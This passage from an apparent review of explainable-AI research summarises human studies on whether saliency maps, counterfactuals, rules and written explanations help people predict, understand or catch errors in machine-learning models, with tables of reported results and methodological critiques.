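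Pafla and colleagues suspect that readers check whether the highlights match the words they would have picked, and take a match as a sign of a good explanation. The researchers call this *explanation confirmation bias* and noticed it in themselves while preparing the study. If readers generally behave this way, content overlap will be a better predictor of how much people like an explanation than of whether they spot the AI's mistakes.

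### Attention maps from people and networks

For images, how researchers record the areas people find relevant can matter as much as the formula. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, had 25 people sort 60 photographs into six categories, such as lighthouse, office and desert, three times. The first time, an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The second time, they deliberately looked at the most relevant areas, and the third time, they outlined the most relevant area with a mouse.

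The researchers pooled the marks of all 25 people and kept the 5% of each image with the most weight. They did the same with heat maps from Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, for the image classifier ResNet-152. They chose 5% because earlier work had found that human and machine maps become hard to tell apart at around 20%. Because the human and machine areas were the same size, precision, recall and the Dice score were equal.

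Averaged over the three tasks, the Dice score between people and the network was 0.43 for objects such as lighthouses, 0.26 for indoor scenes and 0.11 for landscapes. A lighthouse is an obvious thing to mark, but no part of a desert is more typical than another, so some participants outlined nearly all the sand and others a small piece.

Müller and colleagues also calculated Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two maps rise and fall together across the whole image. (Unlike rank correlation, it uses the values themselves.) The results for people's drawings show how much the choice of score matters:

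| Drawings compared with Grad-CAM | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score, top 5% only | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Pearson's correlation, whole map | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The Dice score showed almost no overlap between people and the network on landscapes, but their correlation was as high there as on lighthouses. Reporting only one of these scores would mislead readers.

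The human maps overlapped more with one another (average Dice score 0.45) than with the network's maps (0.27). However, the 0.45 score compares the same group of people doing different tasks, so it doesn't show how well two individuals would agree.

### What low overlap means

Low overlap has at least three possible causes: the model may use unsuitable parts of the image, the explanation method may misreport which parts the model used, or people may be wrong about which parts matter. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tried to separate these causes by hiding all but the chosen 5% of each image and asking both people and the network to classify what was left.

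People did better with areas other people had chosen. In the harder of two experiments, 24 participants saw a category name and then an image fragment, and decided whether they matched. They made errors on about 8% of fragments from human gaze or drawings, 12% from Grad-CAM and 14% from another attribution method, XRAI. Grad-CAM fragments led to errors mainly with objects. For example, Grad-CAM often highlighted the base of a lighthouse instead of the more distinctive top. XRAI fragments led to errors mainly with indoor scenes and landscapes.

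For objects, the network's top five guesses included the correct category for 80% of the fragments people had drawn, but only 50% of XRAI's fragments and 30% of Grad-CAM's. People had picked out areas that were more useful to the network than the areas in its own explanations. Some of the low overlap on objects may therefore come from the explanation method rather than from a difference in how the network and people recognize objects.

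That conclusion is tentative, because a photograph that is 95% blacked out is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network failed on every fragment of an indoor scene, no matter how it was chosen. It also did poorly with gaze fragments, which are scattered blobs, although people handled them easily.

### Human and machine counterfactuals

For counterfactual explanations, researchers compare the changes that people and machines make, because there is no list of important words to compare. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed people images that a neural network had mislabelled and asked them to edit each one so that the network would label it correctly. Forty-two people edited 50 handwritten digits, and five people edited 30 simple drawings, giving 2,250 edited images. Four algorithms, including the smallest-change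 method of Wachter and colleagues, produced counterfactuals for the same mistakes.

To measure the size of an edit, the researchers added up the changes to all the pixels (the L1 distance). They also used the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes and gives more weight to large changes. On the digits, people made much larger edits than three of the four algorithms. The researchers told half of the 42 people to make the smallest possible changes. That group's edits were smaller than the other group's but still larger than those three algorithms'.

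People also tended to turn the image into a typical example of the right category. When the network misclassified a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. The network's average confidence in the right label was 0.94 for the digits people had edited and between 0.33 and 0.66 for those the algorithms had edited.

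The study is good evidence that the smallest change to an image is not the change a person would make. It is weaker evidence about explanation, because the participants had to help a program label an image correctly, which encourages clear, large edits. The researchers also averaged everyone's edits to an image before comparing them with the algorithms' edits, and an average may look more typical than any one person's drawing. The result also doesn't carry over directly to loans, where a £15,000 change in income is easy to see but a smaller change is easier to achieve.

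### Does overlap reward flattering explanations?

When a model relies on features that no person would choose, as in the epilepsy example, a false explanation can get a higher overlap score than a true one. Suppose the loan model has learned from past data that applicants who mention months in their notes often fail to repay, and it refuses the applicant because of *March* and *June*. An accurate explanation highlights those two words and has an IoU of 0 with the loan officer's marks. A tool that ignores the model and highlights anything that sounds like money trouble could get an IoU of 1.

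Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, extend this objection to the whole aim of giving people intuitive explanations. They distinguish an *explanation*, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a *justification*, which gives good reasons for it. In AI, the two often differ. If researchers present heat maps as successful because they cover the parts of an image that people would look at, they will come to favour methods that produce such maps, whether or not the model used those parts. The maps then persuade people to trust the model instead of helping them decide whether to. Freiesleben and König accept that people also offer justifications in place of their real reasons, but see no reason to hold AI explanations to the same low standard.

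This objection applies to using overlap to grade explanations, but overlap with human marks can also be used to evaluate the model when researchers have separate evidence that an explanation is faithful. The dermatologist rejected the skin lesion model because the highlights revealed a problem, which a tool tuned to agree with doctors would have hidden. In the loan example, an IoU of 0 from a trustworthy tool would be the first sign that the model was refusing people loans because they mentioned months.

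Freiesleben and König want explanations to be simple, and they support testing with people whether an explanation serves its purpose. But simplifying an explanation can change its content, as mentioning only a few causes does. Pafla and colleagues showed participants only the machine's top 15 words, partly to make the highlights more human-like, but this also hid any influence the remaining words had.

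The reply depends on that separate evidence of faithfulness, for example from erasure tests, which remove the highlighted parts and measure how far the model's confidence falls. The reply also doesn't show that overlap measures understanding, because in the study by Pafla and colleagues, even highlights made by people did not significantly improve readers' judgements.

Low overlap may not mean that the model is at fault, even when the explanation is faithful. Some of the highlights the dermatologist saw extended beyond the visible edge of a lesion into the surrounding skin. These count as errors under the overlap score, but cancer cells can spread past the pigmented area, and the dermatologist wondered whether the model was detecting changes too subtle for doctors to see.

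## Does an explanation help people predict what the AI will do?

A prediction test is also called a simulation test. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two kinds in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and work out what would have to change to get a different output.

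Researchers often simplify the counterfactual test by changing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because it is easier to run with many cases than asking people to invent their own changes.

Suppose again that the loan model refuses anyone who earns less than £45,000 and owes more than £5,000. In a forward question, people predict what it decides about someone who earns £38,000 and owes £6,000 (it refuses). In a counterfactual question, they predict what it would have decided about the original applicant, who earned £30,000 and owed £8,000, if the applicant had owed only £2,000 (it lends).

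In both tests, the correct answer is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong. If the model refuses a loan to somebody who would have repaid it, anyone who predicted an offer is marked wrong.

### Running a simulation test

Hase and Bansal's forward test had four steps:

1. People studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They put the examples away and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
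3. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. The first test matters because people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone. The researchers also kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs, since many explanations reveal the answer. For example, LIME's explanations came with the model's predicted output, so a person who had them during the test could read the answer from them.

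In the counterfactual test, people could look at the explanation while answering, because it explained the original input and the question was about an altered one. The researchers chose the alterations so that half changed the model's output.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, so the results may not apply to people without training. They predicted whether a neural network would call a film review positive or negative, or whether it would classify a person's income as above $50,000. Of the five explanation methods, LIME improved accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, and a method that showed a similar past case improved counterfactual accuracy (predicting the network's output for an altered input) by nearly 10 points. The other results were inconclusive. These two improvements are also uncertain, because the margins of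 error were about 9 points and the researchers made 20 comparisons, one of which could be expected to look significant by chance.

A counterfactual test can reveal when an explanation gives a sufficient reason for an output but doesn't help people predict what would happen without that reason. In one such failure, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and a rule-based explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network rated it negative. The rule no longer applied, so it could not help anyone predict the new rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

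Explanations that work well for forward simulation may not work well for counterfactual simulation, and vice versa. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), faithful explanations and short ones worked equally well for forward simulation, and short ones worked best under time pressure. For counterfactual simulation, the best explanations were robust, meaning that they change little when the input changes slightly.

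Because everyone in Hase and Bansal's study took the test without explanations first, some of the improvement could have come from practice. Researchers usually address this with a control group. They randomly assign people to see the examples with or without explanations, and everyone takes the test once. This requires more participants, and human studies are already hard to scale. Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can bypass the explanations.

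### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the control group predicts 60% of the model's decisions correctly and the group with explanations predicts 72%. The gain is 12 percentage points, and the ratio is 72/60 = 1.2. These two measures can rank explanations differently, since an improvement from 80% to 92% is also 12 points but has a ratio of only 1.15. Neither measure shows how much of the accuracy is luck. Guessing between two possible outputs gets 50%, so the control group was only 10 points better than guessing and the group with explanations was 22 points better. The safest approach is to report both groups' accuracy along with the score for guessing.

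Right-or-wrong scoring works less well when there are many possible outputs. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) asked 69 people to predict the moves of an AI playing an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. They scored each prediction by how much worse the AI rated the predicted move than the one it made, so a person who picked an equally good move lost nothing. With this scoring, results for two versions of the explanations differed visibly on 6 of 17 moves, compared with only one under right-or-wrong scoring. One version listed the AI's top five options for its previous move. The list helped people when the game continued along the same lines, but misled them when the latest move had made it out of date.

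A person may also read an explanation perfectly and still make a wrong prediction, because the heat map or set of weights points to the wrong output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) therefore scores counterfactual answers against both the explanation and the AI's output, which helps to distinguish people who misread the explanation from those it misled.

### When people assume the AI agrees with them

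People can do well on a simulation test without learning anything about the model. Suppose the loan model makes the right decision in 90% of cases, and an experienced loan officer always knows the right decision. If the officer always predicts the decision they would make themselves, they will predict 90% of the model's decisions correctly, with or without an explanation.

The officer's score equals the model's accuracy on the test cases. If the researchers choose equal numbers of the model's right and wrong decisions, the score falls to 50%. Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases this way. Without this balancing, there may be little room for an explanation to improve people's predictions. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), people predicted a model's output well before they saw any explanations, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them to simulate the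 model and not to use their own criteria.

This habit, called belief projection, persists even when people are paid to predict accurately. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. People's predictions were highly correlated with their own choices. They projected their preferences onto the AI about as much as onto other people, and the researchers found no evidence that experience with AI improved people's predictions.

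### Bayesian teaching

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, tested whether explanations can correct this habit. They told 631 people that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. The robot was actually a neural network called ResNet-50. For each of 150 images, people chose which of two categories the robot would pick. One image showed a barn, which the robot had labelled "flagpole".

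The researchers scored agreement with the AI, which they called fidelity, separately from accuracy about what the image showed. If an image shows a barn but the AI called it something else, a person who answers "barn" is accurate but has not predicted the AI's answer. To keep the two scores distinct, they included 100 images that the AI had got wrong and only 50 that it had got right.

Bayesian teaching is a way of choosing examples that should lead a particular learner to a particular conclusion. For each image, the researchers looked for four example images, two from each category, that would lead a simulated reader to pick the AI's answer. The simulated reader was a modified version of the same network, and its probability of picking the AI's category was:

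P(AI's category) = fit with the AI's category / (fit with the AI's category + fit with the other category)

Here, "fit" is how likely the image is to belong with the two examples from a category. If the fit is 0.8 for the flagpole examples and 0.2 for the barn examples, the probability is 0.8. Examples counted as helpful if they pushed the probability above 0.8. The researchers used the same principle to make saliency maps, by finding the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer.

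They compared 15 conditions, each with examples (none, helpful or random), saliency maps (none, coloured or blurred) and category names (real, or just "Category A" and "Category B"). They left out the three combinations with neither examples nor real names, in which people could only have guessed. The table compares people who saw real names, helpful examples and saliency maps with a control group who saw only the image and the names. The first three rows show imaginary participants.

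| Participant | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows every image and assumes the AI does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Predicts the AI perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Control group | 85% | 33% | 50% |
| Group with full explanations | 79% | 44% | 55% |

The control group's answers were closest to those of someone who assumes the AI agrees with them, although the group's overall score of 50% might suggest guessing. The more familiar the categories were, the better people predicted the AI's correct answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes.

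Saliency maps helped people predict the AI's mistakes, probably by showing that it had focused on an odd part of the image, but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Examples made no clear difference on average. Those chosen to be helpful led to better predictions than random ones when the AI was right, but there was no clear difference when it was wrong.

The overall gain of five points depends on the AI's unusually high number of mistakes. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the control group would have scored about 80% and the group with explanations about 75%. The explanations would have reduced people's accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. Part of their effect was to make people more suspicious, which helps when two thirds of the answers are wrong. Studies should therefore report results for the AI's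 right and wrong outputs separately.

Researchers can also ask questions that common sense alone won't answer. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) adds a task in which people identify where a model performs poorly. The researchers deliberately gave the model too little data for certain ranges of input, so the correct answers depended on the model's errors rather than on general beliefs about the subject.

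### Where heat maps helped and where they failed

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested six attribution methods on three image tasks. Of the 1,150 people who took part, 723 passed the study's checks and were included in the analysis. Each person had three short training sessions, each showing five images and the model's predictions. After each session, they predicted the model's output for seven new images shown without explanations. They could look back at the training examples, so the test didn't depend on memory.

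Some people trained with heat maps from one of the six methods, and others trained without explanations. A third group saw heat maps that highlighted the most eye-catching parts of each image and had nothing to do with the model. This control tested whether any coloured overlay would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without explanations and combined the results from the three sessions into one ratio.

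| Task | Ratios for the six methods | Significantly better than no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.06 to 1.34 | Grad-CAM (1.34), Occlusion (1.22), SmoothGrad (1.20) |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.05 to 1.13 | Saliency (1.13), SmoothGrad (1.13), Integrated Gradients (1.11) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.90 to 1.00 | None |

The irrelevant heat map had ratios between 0.94 and 1.02, so the improvements on the first two tasks probably came from information about the model.

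In the husky task, the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and a heat map shows this at a glance. In the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, compared with 63% for people who had trained without explanations. The leaf task was hard for people who weren't botanists, and the heat maps drew their attention to details such as veins and leaf edges. Heat maps failed in the fox task, where the two foxes look alike and the model often confused them. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heat maps show which parts of an image the model used, but not which features of those parts mattered. Knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help unless you also know whether the model was responding to their shape, size or colour.

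The researchers then checked whether computed scores could have predicted these results. Methods that scored better on faithfulness, measured with an erasure test, were no more useful to people and, if anything, slightly less useful. Simpler heat maps were more useful in the husky task, but simplicity did not explain the failure on foxes. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two categories. The more alike they were, the less the heat maps helped.

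This supports the "where, not what" explanation, but the study used only three tasks, which differed in many other ways. The heat maps from different methods differed in appearance as well as faithfulness, so the study can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

### How correct does an explanation need to be?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of the explanations. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. There was no real AI. The researchers generated each line as a random sequence of ups and downs, then added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) somewhere along it. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily tell which one mattered without the explanation, and outside knowledge would not help them.

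The explanation was a heat map over part of the line. A fully correct heat map covered the added peak or valley. For other groups, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right area. It otherwise looked the same in every group. Unlike in Colin and colleagues' study, participants had the explanation during the test, but it didn't reveal the answer because it only showed where to look. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and predicted another 20 without feedback. They then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

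| Overlap with the right area | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. It was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but that comparison was inconclusive because the true effect could have been anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. The researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more from 70% to 55%.

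Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But people with 70% overlap were only four points above guessing, so their accuracy could not fall much further. An easier task might have shown a steadier decline.

The averages also don't show how much people differed. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Some people may never have understood the format, since 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas when asked about the pattern and didn't mention the line underneath.

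Of the 23 people who correctly predicted at least 80% of the outputs when shown fully correct heat maps, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people may have learned to associate certain shapes under the heat map with each class without working out the rule, or they may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. The researchers may also have misclassified some of the short answers. Follow-up interviews, or tests on new lines for which the right and wrong rules give different answers, would help distinguish these possibilities.

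The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a partly wrong heat map is worse than none. The imaginary AI also never made a mistake, so a heat map that was right about the AI was always right about the lines too. A real model may rely on something misleading, and a correct explanation would then point to it.

### Predicting the model and spotting its mistakes

A person who can predict a model may still not know when it is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that people might understand:

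- The task: whether an applicant would repay the loan.
- The model: whether it will offer the loan.
- The model's errors: where its decision differs from the right one.

Simulation tests measure only how well people understand the model. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations can improve this understanding even when people know nothing about the subject, but cannot improve people's understanding of the task or the model's errors unless they have some relevant intuition.

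Their example is an alien who can't read human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball" in an article that the model has labelled "sport". The alien can learn that this string of symbols makes the model answer "sport", and so get better at predicting the model's answers. But the alien can't know whether basketball is a sport, so it can't tell whether the model is right.

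Methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals calculate an explanation from the model alone, so the explanation contains no information about the right answer beyond what is already in the model. Chen and colleagues assume that the model's output is its best answer. If so, someone who sees that output and has no intuition about the task can do no better than accept it, with or without an explanation.

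This applies to a person's best guess about a single case. A model's confidence also comes from the model alone. A confidence score of 51% could reasonably make even the alien less sure of an answer, but it wouldn't be a reason to choose a different one.

People with relevant intuitions can use an explanation to notice that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as an applicant's ethnicity, or that it used a relevant fact in the wrong direction, for example by counting a higher income against the applicant. An explanation may also teach people something new. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, partly because people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than a particular street. Few readers would have guessed this, but they could use it once they understood why it worked.

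Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuition by asking 242 people to use someone's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. Everyone saw an invented model's prediction and which of the two facts it had supposedly relied on. For some people, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the real feature names.

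The explanation itself made a smaller difference among the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 91% of predictions when the explanation highlighted education and supported their beliefs, and with 84% of the same predictions when it highlighted age.

The experiment shows that intuition affects whether people accept an AI's answer, but not whether it helps them find the AI's errors, because the profiles were made up and had no right answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems.

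*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that an explanation can help only with information that people have not already used, and proposes collecting their unaided decisions first to measure how much useful information they have left unused. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people's decisions improved more when the AI had more information that they lacked. A loan officer who already considers income and card debt will gain little from being told that the model does too, even if the officer can then predict its decisions accurately.

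## Which explanation formats do people understand best?

No explanation format has performed best in every study. One reason is that some researchers ask people to rate their understanding while others test it, and the two methods often give different results.

Another reason is that explanations in different formats usually differ in content too. Content is the information an explanation gives about the model, and format is the form that information takes. "Card debt −0.31" and "Your card debt counted against you about three quarters as much as your low income" have almost the same content in different formats. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" has different content, because it gives an income at which the decision would have changed. If applicants understood the last one best, the cause could be its wording or that extra fact.

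### Separating content from format

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to vary the two separately. They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and analysed answers from 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Participants read about fictional patients and saw each one's estimated risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer, along with an explanation from one of two feature attribution methods:

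- Occlusion-1 changes one of the patient's features to a baseline value, such as an age of 40 or no difficulty swallowing, and records how far the predicted risk moves.
- SHAP makes the same kind of change alongside many combinations of the other features and takes a weighted average of the results.

Everyone saw SHAP results as a bar chart and Occlusion-1 results as either a bar chart or a list of sentences. They rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood each explanation. SHAP had no sentence version because the researchers could not think of sentences that would be both true to the method and easy to follow.

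| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1, text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both groups rated Occlusion-1 above SHAP when the researchers pooled its text and chart versions, but only the text version was clearly ahead of the SHAP chart, by 0.80 points among the public and 0.67 among the students. The public also rated the Occlusion-1 text above the Occlusion-1 chart, so the format seems to have made the difference for them. The students rated the Occlusion-1 chart about as highly as the text, so they may have preferred Occlusion-1's simpler content, but the chart's lead over the SHAP chart was not statistically significant.

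Rago and colleagues also tested understanding by asking people to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Most results were close to chance. Only the medical students did reliably better, and only for Occlusion-1. Results for the two methods did not clearly differ. The researchers did not compare text with charts on this test, so they have no evidence that the higher ratings for text reflected better understanding.

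One of the wrong descriptions was that a percentage is the feature's share of the predicted risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 31.9%, Occlusion-1 gave 30.8 percentage points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age and 22.1 for indigestion. The six figures in the explanation add up to about 108, more than three times the predicted risk, so they can't be shares of it. They overlap because the risk factors reinforce one another, so removing any one of them removes much of the risk.

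### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules in a hospital

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, collected ratings from 39 nurses and physicians at two US health systems. Their model estimated whether a patient on a ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians reviewed five realistic high-risk patients and saw three explanations of each prediction, in random order:

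- The attribution listed the measurements that had most affected the predicted risk, with a score for each.
- The counterfactual replaced as few of the patient's measurements as possible with other patients' values, until the predicted risk fell out of the top 5%.
- The rule gave conditions, such as a heart rate above 92, that together were enough to keep the predicted risk in the top 5%.

The clinicians rated their agreement that they understood the explanation on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.88 for attributions, 0.67 for counterfactuals and 0.66 for rules. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and patients, attributions scored 0.23 points higher than counterfactuals and 0.22 points higher than rules, and both differences were statistically significant. A final questionnaire about each format in general found no significant differences, with averages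 of 0.85 for attributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.82 for rules.

The gaps between formats were also small compared with other influences. Explanations for the third patient scored 0.24 points lower than those for the first, so the patient mattered about as much as the format. Clinicians who started with one more point of trust in medical AI rated their understanding 0.34 points higher.

The formats also differed in content. Brown and colleagues included in each attribution the five measurements with the largest scores, plus every measurement that appeared in the other two explanations. The attributions may therefore have scored well because they contained more information. Yet 30 of 39 clinicians preferred an attribution with only the top few features, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule. Eighteen of the 39 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

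The study recorded whether clinicians revised their own list of the five most important warning signs after each explanation. Attributions prompted 0.81 changes on average, rules 0.68 and counterfactuals 0.54. These changes measure how much an explanation influenced clinicians, which it can do even if they misread it. The study did not test whether they understood the model.

### Adding words to highlights and charts

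Written explanations have done particularly well in ratings. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews. The interviewees mentioned signs such as contradictions, excessive detail and a pushy tone. The researchers then had a language model write explanations based on these signs. One explanation was that a reviewer had bought the same toy as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son.

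Another 166 people compared these explanations with coloured highlights on the words that most influenced a classifier. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and 0.83 for mental effort. The effect sizes, which divide these averages by the standard deviation of the ratings, were 1.29 and 0.66. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

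These results are limited evidence of understanding. Ratings of understandability and satisfaction had a correlation of about 0.99, so the questionnaire could not distinguish understanding an explanation from liking it. The text also differed in content from the highlights. The researchers prompted the language model to judge each review for itself and, in a second prompt, asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The text could therefore be plausible without being faithful to the classifier, and the researchers did not check faithfulness.

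Naveed and colleagues limit their conclusion to fake reviews. Real and fake reviews use much the same words, so highlighting "great" or "recommend" gives a reader little information. The researchers expect highlighting to work better where single words make the meaning clear, as in classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the original chart and adding text. They showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including LIME, SHAP and heat maps, with and without a description written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. People rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

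Average understanding rose from 3.61 without text to 3.96 with it, a gain of 0.35 points, or 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes. Trust in the predictions rose by 0.26 points (0.39 standard deviations). In an earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, understanding rose by a similar amount, 0.43 points.

Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts. The smallest gain, 0.19 points, was for highlighted words in a biography, which people already rated as the easiest to understand. The largest, 0.53 points, was for a heat map of a faulty circuit board. These differences between charts could have been due to chance. Ratings rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools.

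Here too, the text both described the chart and added information. The circuit board description included an earlier study's finding that such heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives readers a reason to trust the tool but doesn't help them understand how the model found the fault. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the charts correctly, so the gain may partly reflect greater confidence.

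### Counterfactuals that people like

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured both ratings and performance. They told 127 people about an app called SafeLimit, which judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach.

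Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 practice cases, each followed by the right answer and an explanation, and then in 40 new cases without either. One group received counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group received causal ones ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"). The control group was told only that John was over the limit.

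| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy over the control group by about five points. The two-point gap between counterfactual and causal explanations was not significant, but the gaps in satisfaction and trust were large (0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations). People tended to be less satisfied with causal explanations than with no explanation, though not significantly. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal sentence only repeated a number people could already see, while the counterfactual added a new one. The two explanations therefore differed in content, since only the counterfactual included the fact that 3 units would have been low enough.

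The type of feature affected accuracy more clearly than the type of explanation did. In the final test, people were more accurate when asked to consider a categorical feature (gender or stomach fullness) than a continuous one (weight or drinking time). They also improved between practice and test only on the categorical features, whichever explanation they had received. This may be because the categorical features had fewer possible values, since the cases included only two genders but 60 different drinking times. Similarly, a loan applicant might learn more from a counterfactual about having missed a payment than from one about the exact size of a debt.

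In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) examined whether familiarity with the subject changes these results. Alongside SafeLimit, they used ChemSafe, an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe had the same numbers and logic as SafeLimit but unfamiliar labels. Units of alcohol became pH, and stomach fullness became a "PNEC rating".

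In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones for both apps, but predicted the apps' decisions equally accurately with either. Familiarity with the subject affected accuracy more. People correctly predicted 66% of decisions by SafeLimit, which covered the more familiar subject, and 56% of ChemSafe's.

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the cases were about themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, counterfactuals brought their decisions slightly closer to the app's, but only because they helped when the app judged the situation safe. When it judged the situation unsafe, causal explanations worked better. In both cases, the more effective explanation was the one that mentioned the danger, either as something that would have happened or as something that had. So the benefit may have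 come from mentioning the danger rather than from the counterfactual form.

The last two experiments, with 184 and 186 people, reversed all the apps' decisions and explanations, so that in SafeLimit, drinking less would put someone over the limit. Agreement with SafeLimit fell to 42% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while agreement with ChemSafe was 52% and 53%. People seem to have projected their own beliefs onto the app, despite 16 examples to the contrary, so much of SafeLimit's advantage in the first experiment probably came from what they already knew about alcohol. The preference for counterfactuals also disappeared once the explanations made no sense.

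### One value or a range of values

An interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature within which the changed result would still hold, rather than a single value such as an income of £45,000. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two types in a study of 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with help from an AI. Each person received single-value counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would lower its predicted price by 50,000.

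For the first 20 houses, people saw the AI's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The single-value group was ahead by 0.12 and the SHAP group by 0.10, but both differences could have been chance. Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that an interval is better than a single value.

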